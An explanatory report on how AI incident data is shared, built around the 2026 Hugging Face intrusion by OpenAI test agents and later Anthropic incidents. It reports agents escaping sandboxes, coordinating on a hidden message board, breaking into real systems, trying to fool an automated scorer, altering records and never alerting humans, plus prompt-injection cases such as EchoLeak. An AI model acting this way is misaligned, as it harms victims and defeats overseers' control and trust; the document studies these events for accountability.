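# How AI incident data is shared between investigators, police and independent safety researchers

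## Who holds incident data and why it is kept confidential

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) roughly defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people, property, legal rights or critical infrastructure. There are several competing definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares them and finds that they differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD and the European Union's AI Act count only events that caused harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly did. The broader definition is more useful for learning from incidents because a near miss can leave the same records as an accident.

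Records that could explain the cause of an AI incident are mostly held privately. Public databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases lack such records. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and public advisories describe what happened. The advisories do not contain enough information to tell whether the model misidentified the hidden text as a user request or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway, two failures that would probably need different fixes.

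The people who ask for incident data are either incident responders or independent safety researchers. Responders are those whose job is to contain, investigate or act on an incident. They include staff of the developer and the victim, hired forensic firms, regulators, security agencies and police. Independent safety researchers work outside both the developer and the state, and study why the system behaved as it did to prevent a repeat.

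### What each party wants

The company that developed the model first wants to contain the incident. Its technical, legal and security teams have to stop the system, fix the vulnerability and assess the damage. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the outsiders who may join these teams: outside counsel, forensic consultants, contractors who check whether an attacker caused the incident and, in serious cases, government agencies. Lawyers are therefore involved from the start, and part of their job is to limit the company's liability.

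A victim wants to stop the harm and find out what it has lost. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could take the steps described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing why the agents did it: it replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists, reported the matter to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

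A forensic firm works out who or what caused an event and in what order things happened. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), the firm's findings must survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. The firm therefore has to document who handled each file and show that nobody altered it. Police have to do the same, but for the narrower purpose of identifying a suspect and proving an offence. Most serious offences require proof of a person's state of mind, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acted without instructions.

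Regulators look at compliance. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists the kind of questions an official would ask a developer, such as how long the company took to detect the event, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, and whether it had secured its test environment. A security agency cares more about who else is exposed and whether a hostile state is involved. It looks for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a network address or a file fingerprint, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker reached them.

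Independent safety researchers want to explain the model's behaviour, which takes far more data than an engineer needs to shut out an attacker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a list of what a proper inquiry would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list includes complete transcripts, the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data to count how often similar incidents occurred there. METR would also like ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

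### What the data consists of and who has it

| Data | What it contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The inputs, actions and outputs of one AI run and, where kept, its written reasoning | The developer; often also the deployer, the business that put the model into a product |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers | The developer, often alone |
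| System logs | Times, tool use, access records, results from safety filters | The developer, deployer and cloud host, each for its own machines |
| Training records | Training data, human feedback, notes of changes between versions | The developer |
| User conversations | Requests, answers, uploaded files, personal details | The developer or deployer; the user may have a copy |
| Victim data | Server logs, lists of stolen files, records of loss or injury | The victim, then its forensic firm and the police |

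Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigator's access shapes an inquiry more than the type of AI system does. They distinguish white-box access (the model's internals and training data), grey-box access (the deployed product's prompts and logs) and black-box access (only inputs and outputs). In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can examine its logs and the documents the assistant consulted, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause by probing the system, so its conclusions are less certain. There is no standard procedure for the developer to share the evidence that the others lack. An independent safety researcher starts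 with the same limited access as the regulator but has none of its legal powers.

Developers also have incomplete incident data. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. After a computer break-in, the victim's servers may hold the best record of the damage.

Some evidence is also lost without anyone deciding to withhold it. The model's internal state during a run and the exact text in its context are rarely kept after the run ends, though logs are kept longer. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend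 full storage for a default period that an investigation can extend, which helps only if somebody notices the incident before that period ends.

### Grounds for secrecy, and when each runs out

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists intellectual property, reputation, legal liability and misuse of the disclosed information among the obstacles to reporting. Embarrassment is a weak legal ground for withholding incident data, but an organization that wants to avoid it can cite any of the other reasons instead.

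Trade secrecy protects a company's investment in designing and training its models, and it can also cover parts of an incident record. METR (2026) sorts the data that companies entrust to it into four tiers of sensitivity. Outputs that include hidden chain of thought go in the third tier, and internal incidents go in the fourth and most sensitive, along with model architectures and release dates. Raw reasoning text has commercial value because a rival could train its own model on it. When OpenAI let outside investigators study the Hugging Face intrusion, it kept a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from an outside report before publication. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could quote only thirty raw snippets of reasoning "for IP reasons", while the private version had over a hundred.

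A trade secret has no fixed term. It lasts until the information gets out or loses its value to competitors, which may not take long for a superseded model. A developer could reasonably agree to release text from a retired model on a set date, though trade secret law does not oblige it to. Kolt and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, other developers and outside experts should receive a description of the hazardous behaviour, and only government should receive the architecture and training methods. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has proposed a reporting hub that would similarly give the public less detail than officials.

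Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. Secrecy protects a company from having its own findings used against it in court, and Kolt and colleagues note that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that exchange between companies quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties or liability. Both sources have an interest in the matter, since the Forum's members are the companies that would pay and several of the 2024 paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, but the incentive they describe is real enough. This reason for secrecy lasts until the case is settled, a court gives final judgment or the period for suing expires, any of which can be years away. A safe harbour, a promise in law or contract not to pursue people who report within stated rules, would remove much of it at once.

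User privacy has no fixed expiry date. Transcripts can contain health questions, passwords and the names of people who never used the system, and the interest in keeping those private may outlast the company. Users can consent to disclosure, but each only for themselves. The usual alternative is de-identification, which removes details that would reveal who reported an event or who was involved, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a technical approach in which an AI investigator reads the saved conversations inside a sealed hardware environment and answers the provider's questions about the incident, and the provider never sees the messages. In the demonstration, a user complains that a private reference number has appeared in a request to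 an unfamiliar address. The investigator can retrieve that conversation, but is instructed to omit private values the answer does not need. The provider therefore has to rely on a summary it cannot compare with the original.

Of the reasons for keeping incident data confidential, protecting a criminal case has the clearest end point. Police withhold evidence so that suspects do not destroy records and witnesses do not change their accounts, and prosecutors want jurors who have not already read the file. Those reasons mostly end with a decision not to charge, or with a verdict and any appeal. The end point is unclear when nobody formally closes the investigation.

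National security secrecy protects knowledge of what a system can do to an adversary, how an agency learned about an attack, and unrepaired weaknesses in government computers. The government that imposes the secrecy also decides when it ends, and outsiders have few ways to check that decision. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports kept within one state agency are of little use to the federal and allied officials best placed to act on them, so they want confidentiality rules that allow the reports to be shared.

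Victims may want an incident kept confidential, for the sake of their customers or their own peace, or they may want it made public. Letting them choose protects their control over information about what happened to them, and they can change their minds at any time. However, one victim's consent does not cover another's data, and a court can usually override a victim's refusal to share.

The last reason for confidentiality is that others could copy a published attack. Security researchers handle ordinary software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish after an agreed time. Once the maker has issued a fix and users have installed it, there is less reason for secrecy. This approach suits AI models less well, because an attack that works on one model may work on others and a complete fix may not exist. Even so, the risk of copycats seems to explain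 only part of the secrecy. In the EchoLeak case, the details of the model's reasoning stayed private after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

Holders of incident data have real reason to be careful about who receives it, because sharing a transcript creates one more place it can leak from. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key and used up about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems while a bug had left some sensitive model outputs accessible. METR believes the attackers did not find the bug and that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

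These grounds overlap, so when one no longer applies, a holder can rely on another. A transcript that the criminal case doesn't restrict may still contain a customer's medical history, and one with no personal details may still be worth money to a competitor. Arnold and Llerena observe, however, that many of the useful questions about the Hugging Face intrusion came from people reading the public facts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors. A narrower release would have reached fewer of them.

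### Reporting, sharing and response

The Forum distinguishes between incident response, incident reporting and information sharing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its damage and recovering from it in real time. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge that is not tied to any one event, such as the exchange the Forum's members agreed to in 2025. The Forum warns against conflating reporting with sharing, because companies will share less if joining an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report.

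In an invented example, a travel company uses an AI agent to handle refunds. One night the agent emails 400 customers' card details to an outside address. A week later, someone leaks the transcript of that run to a newspaper.

A prosecutor reading the leaked log wants to know who owns the address in it. She needs the original from the company's server, because anyone might have edited the leaked copy. She also wishes the newspaper had not printed the address, because its owner can now wipe his machines. The company's lawyer is more concerned about a line showing that an automated alert went off two days earlier and nobody answered it, which he considers the customers' best evidence. A safety researcher is interested in the reasoning text, where the model treated a sentence in a customer's uploaded document as if it were an instruction from the company. She wants the records of every other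 run in which the agent encountered such a document, and she wants to run the model again with the sentence removed.

In this story, engineers completed the response within hours by reading the transcript and cutting off the agent's email access. Reporting consists of the lawyer's notice to the data protection authority, which gives the date, the number of customers and a short description, but leaves out the reasoning text. Sharing happens when the company's security staff send other firms the wording of the planted sentence so that those firms can test their own agents, without mentioning the customers or the missed alert. Even if the company did all three promptly and honestly, the researcher would still not have what she needs. A stricter reporting law might not help her either because, as Sidhu and colleagues found, there is no consensus on whether incident reports should support a causal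 analysis or only flag events for someone else to investigate.

Whether she gets further depends on somebody arranging access to the data. Any such arrangement, in AI or in an older field, can be described by who held the data, who got access, on what terms, and what stayed hidden. The terms include any redaction right and any use restriction, which is a rule on what a recipient may do with the data.

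## The Hugging Face intrusion: police complaint, company inquiry and outside researchers

Three groups investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and published their findings: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a small team from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Hugging Face had its own server logs, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that broke in. The outside researchers saw what OpenAI agreed to show them, which was eventually a great deal, but on terms that critics found too restrictive. Hugging Face also went to the police, but very little is public about the outcome.

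### From the first warnings to the admission

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the most the models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet, but could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for the agents. They could leave messages for each other in this shared store, and flaws in it gave them a way to reach the internet.

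The warning signs began two months before the break-in, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the Artifactory store asking for a missing file. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was also using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The store crashed under heavy agent activity on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

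OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why the messages mattered. Some of its staff had known about the board for weeks. The first people who lacked the incident data they needed therefore worked at the company that held it, and no trade secret or privacy rule prevented their colleagues from sharing it with them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

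Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. On 10 July, one found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

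Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in a post on 16 July. It had recorded more than 17,000 attacker actions and could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind them, but it did not know which model the system used or who was running it. It had also extracted indicators of compromise from the logs but did not list any in the post. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

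On 19 July another monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run. During the cleanup on 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account on the outside platform. Comparing these few technical traces was enough to show that each company had been investigating part of the same incident. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

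Exchanging those traces earlier might have saved time. If the post of 16 July had included the server name, someone at OpenAI could have recognised it. Hugging Face may not have found the name by then, and a victim has good reason not to publish it, since attackers often work through servers hijacked from somebody else. The delay mattered because agents were still at work on 19 July, when they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

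Outsiders were slow to establish the sequence of events because the early accounts did not match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described a break-in through stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes both. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story that relied partly on unnamed sources, put the first contact between the companies on or around 20 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the story without identifying any. It later dated the first contact to 17 July, but confirmed the more damaging point that it had not noticed the attack until about a week after the attack began.

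### What the police are known to have received

Hugging Face's post of 16 July did not name the "law enforcement agencies" it had alerted. Reuters' sources said the FBI was one of them. The FBI declined to comment. There appears to be no public account of what the FBI received, whether it opened a case or which other agencies Hugging Face contacted. OpenAI's technical report mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, JFrog, METR and Redwood, but no police force or government agency.

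The dates imply that anything Hugging Face gave the police by 16 July came from its own side of the attack. Those records could show what the intruder did and where it connected from, but not the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had. OpenAI did not yet know that it held evidence of a break-in at another company. If the FBI wanted the agents' transcripts, it had to ask for them later, and whether it did is not public.

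The nature of the complaint also changed once the attacker turned out to be a partner company's test. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 21 July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint. In the United States, a victim cannot end a federal investigation by withdrawing a complaint, but the main federal computer crime law applies to people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. A prosecutor would therefore want to know what OpenAI's employees knew and when. A safety researcher would ask first for the agent transcripts, but staff messages and the on-call notes from 27 June would be better evidence of what the employees knew.

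There is no sign that the police report delayed publication, despite the common concern that publicity can harm a criminal case. Hugging Face released a detailed technical account on 29 July, 13 days after announcing that it had gone to law enforcement, and OpenAI staff described the attack at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

### Pressure on OpenAI to let outsiders in

OpenAI's first public account was short, and others in the industry objected. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected their demands three days after the admission. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the top-level agent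 knew about the hacking, or whether its goals and those of its subagents had diverged. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Delangue also asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, and to commit $100 million worth of computing resources to cyber defence. Hugging Face could not have answered Schulman's question from its own logs, however open it was willing to be.

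Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) drew a contrast that was embarrassing for OpenAI. Also on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its statement on the incident to say that it was working with CrowdStrike on the technical facts and with METR and Redwood on the models' behaviour. METR dates its agreement with OpenAI to the same day. OpenAI had already promised its own report, so the pressure may not have been decisive, but it probably helped.

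### The terms for METR and Redwood

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt, whom METR hired as a contractor. They worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, then invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. Six resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in general. OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. That question is fair because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve as intended, but it also directs attention to a test that other people had designed.

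OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later, which is probably why some press reports give 7–13 July as the whole period.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked OpenAI for datasets, which it supplied. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. As a result, the investigators could not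 do the reruns that METR lists among the requirements for a proper inquiry.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, almost all of it to have AI agents read the transcripts. METR could not easily have afforded the same analysis at full price for every incident.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. Because raw excerpts of reasoning were capped at thirty, METR paraphrased others and labeled them as paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

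To show readers how much the redactions mattered, METR and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe them where they occurred, and METR put a redaction summary statement at the top of its report. In it, METR certifies that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Some of the noted omissions are small, such as transcript lengths. Another is some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which would matter to anyone trying to explain where the behaviour came from.

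### How the findings changed with more data

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board records | State of METR's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | Clearer view of the agents' reasoning; still unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
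| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | Scale of the attack, order of events and the projects behind it |

If METR had stopped after the planned two days, its published report would have warned readers not to rely on it, because METR did not know how OpenAI had selected the transcripts or how much was missing. On 3 August, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data and offered to proceed without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without the broader data, saying that assembling the complete set would take substantial extra time.

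During the second visit, METR tested how large the gap was. It picked 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with a bigger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On 12 August it gave METR this estimate along with its redactions to the second draft, and invited the team back to look at a fuller set of transcripts.

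OpenAI had also changed its selection method. It had built the set of 285 by searching for signs of specific steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search finds agents that are breaking in but can miss those whose earlier work led up to the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any agent in the test that had touched the main message board during the incident. METR could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely or certain author.

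With nearly complete records, METR counted about 1,200 agents that had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR could also reconstruct the large joint projects that the attack had grown out of and correct earlier mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a project stage, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had coordinated hundreds of others. METR also found that agents had altered some of the records it was analysing, whereas OpenAI reported that none of the attempts to alter records it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

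METR's final analysis found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to a test, as most early coverage had reported. Within hours of finding the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, although it mentioned efforts to deceive the evaluator. METR had not seen that report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

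The difference matters because a developer that thinks its models were looking for answers will hide the answers better, which would not have stopped these agents because they already had them. METR's account suggests that developers should also look at what a model does when it expects to fail a check on its methods. Two teams with access to much of the same evidence emphasised different causes, which illustrates why independent safety researchers want raw transcripts rather than a company's summary.

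METR also found that many agents joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. Server logs could not have shown this. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

### What nobody outside OpenAI has checked

The agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July fell outside the agreed dates. According to OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from its cloud storage that day. Some of the activity came from a different internal model, in the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra. METR had no transcripts from that period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the takeover, and METR could not check whether the takeover had damaged this evidence.

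Training was also off limits, so the best available explanation for the models' behaviour comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from its training runs and found that one run had rewarded models for probing their surroundings when the expected tools did not work, and that this probing became more common during training. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The explanation is plausible, and it is more credible because it does not flatter OpenAI. But outsiders cannot use a published graph to run the training-data searches or ablation tests that METR proposed.

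The same goes for remedies. OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI may be right, and the team that spent six days reading the relevant transcripts was well placed to test the claim, but the agreement excluded both the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned fixes.

OpenAI's report also left out details that would have been easy to include. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that it included neither the prompt OpenAI's researchers had used nor any code, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems. METR supplied some of the missing information, reporting that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise.

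Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany who had no agreement, found some of the activity that the date window had excluded. He told Reuters in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times carried the story as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Other researchers who examined his evidence thought the agents had been testing the network for ways in, but saw no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he identified. The researchers said the probing seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described.

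Wiedermann-Moeller needed nobody's permission, and OpenAI could not redact his findings. But he relied on traces left where an outsider could find them, and he could not see the agents' reasoning. Reuters reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties published them, so this kind of work evidently adds to voluntary disclosure.

### Safety filters that blocked the investigators

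Both the victim and the outside researchers had trouble using commercial AI models to study the attack. Hugging Face needed AI to get through the 17,000 logged actions quickly. It first tried leading models through their developers' paid services, but these blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands and malicious code. The services' filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it thought would normally take days. Running the model itself also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its systems.

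After its admission, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, through a programme for trusted users. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reconstructed most of it. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but said it was not arguing against safety filters as such.

Filters on cyber content also interfered with METR's work at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and three people could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the filters hindered. OpenAI exempted METR from the filters, which METR called crucial to its work, and supplied a less restricted version of the model for some of the analysis. It also raised METR's processing limit from 40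 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

The investigators therefore relied on the company under investigation for the evidence, the tool for reading it and permission to use that tool on this material. The tool was a version of one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that its analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR caught no agent lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also ran short of time to read the agents' output, which came to well over a thousand pages. It ran twelve searches across all the transcripts but read little of the analysis from three, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

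METR thinks careful human readers would have done better work but could not have finished it. A partial remedy for future investigations is to use a model from another developer, or one that the investigators run themselves, as Hugging Face did. The developer under investigation would have to allow its transcripts into another system, and a company that limits published reasoning to thirty excerpts may well refuse.

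### The argument about independence

Critics, many of them in the AI safety community, welcomed the report but objected to the terms of the investigation. They thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow. They also questioned calling an investigation independent when the company under investigation picks the dates, selects the data and can remove material from the report. Some contrasted it with air accident investigation, in which a public body has a legal right to the evidence. More broadly, they worried that OpenAI could take credit for openness and then not invite METR back if it disliked the findings.

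METR does not dispute most of the facts behind this criticism. It published the terms of the arrangement and devoted a long part of its report to limitations. It argues that bringing researchers in early is very valuable, that OpenAI was forthcoming, and that the arrangement "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. METR was working during an ongoing inquiry, while OpenAI's own understanding was still changing. It published its report six and a half weeks after the attack began and gave more detail about the agents' reasoning than OpenAI did.

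The way OpenAI used its power is also evidence that it was not trying to hide what happened in those few days. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence of redaction. OpenAI twice extended the visit and helped to show that its own first dataset was inadequate. It also let METR publish findings that were bad for OpenAI's reputation.

But in a footnote relevant to the critics' case, METR also admitted that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It knew during the investigation that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and it wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

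This weakens the redaction summary statement more than the findings. Many of the findings rest on counts and quotations, and METR explained how it arrived at them. The statement rests on METR's opinion of which omissions were important, and readers cannot test that opinion. METR's wish to be invited back could affect that opinion just as it could affect the wording of a paragraph. The footnote's candour is reassuring about METR's honesty, but it does not show what the judgment calls were.

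The limits on scope restricted learning more than the redactions did. As far as readers can tell, the redactions removed only some numbers, some raw text and some background on one model, while the limits on scope excluded the causes of the behaviour, the later compromise and the quality of OpenAI's response. Trade secrecy might explain why OpenAI would not publish its training methods, but not why METR could not assess the response under the same redaction right that already protected everything else. A better agreement, such as METR might seek in its later dealings with Anthropic, would let the investigators trace the causes first and argue about publication afterwards.

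### Inquiries that OpenAI did not choose

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 31 July to ask for a briefing on how the models had escaped and why OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time. As members of the House minority, they could not compel an answer on their own.

Later inquiries had stronger powers. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the incident. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters (2026), in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI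 disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in cannot have prompted it, though it may well have become part of it.

Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the FTC can issue legally binding demands for records and ask a court to enforce them. No public account has turned up that shows either inquiry using those powers to obtain the transcripts. If either did, OpenAI could contest the demand, but it could not set the seven questions or end the account at 13 July. Investigators could ask for the staff messages from 27 June, the records of 19 July and the training data, regardless of what state law required OpenAI to report.

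However, compelling people to talk makes it harder to learn from them. The nine researchers who spoke to METR were explaining a technical problem to people who had no power to punish their employer. In an interview with the FTC, they would probably bring a lawyer and answer more narrowly. METR's published terms also contain no restriction that would stop a regulator or a plaintiff from relying on its report. That gives OpenAI a reason to care about every sentence in the report, and perhaps to agree to fewer such reports as the legal risk grows.

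The public might also learn less from a compulsory inquiry than from a voluntary one. A Senate committee can publish what it obtains, but it is looking for evidence about who was responsible and whether legislation is needed, and it has no obvious way to analyse 1,300 transcripts of this length. The FTC must generally keep compelled records confidential unless it brings a case. Even if it obtained every transcript from 19 July, which METR never saw, independent safety researchers might never be able to read them.

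## Anthropic's agreements with outside investigators

OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 prompted its competitor Anthropic to check whether its own model, Claude, had done anything similar. Anthropic found four incidents in which versions of Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It missed one at first and found it only while collecting records for METR. On paper, the access Anthropic then promised METR was wider than OpenAI's, and by November Anthropic had given up part of its control over what METR publishes.

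### Four incidents and two searches

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It stopped all such tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in. They found out only because Anthropic had kept its transcripts and reviewed them.

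The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could search.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Each time, it realised the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's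 infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the target was real.

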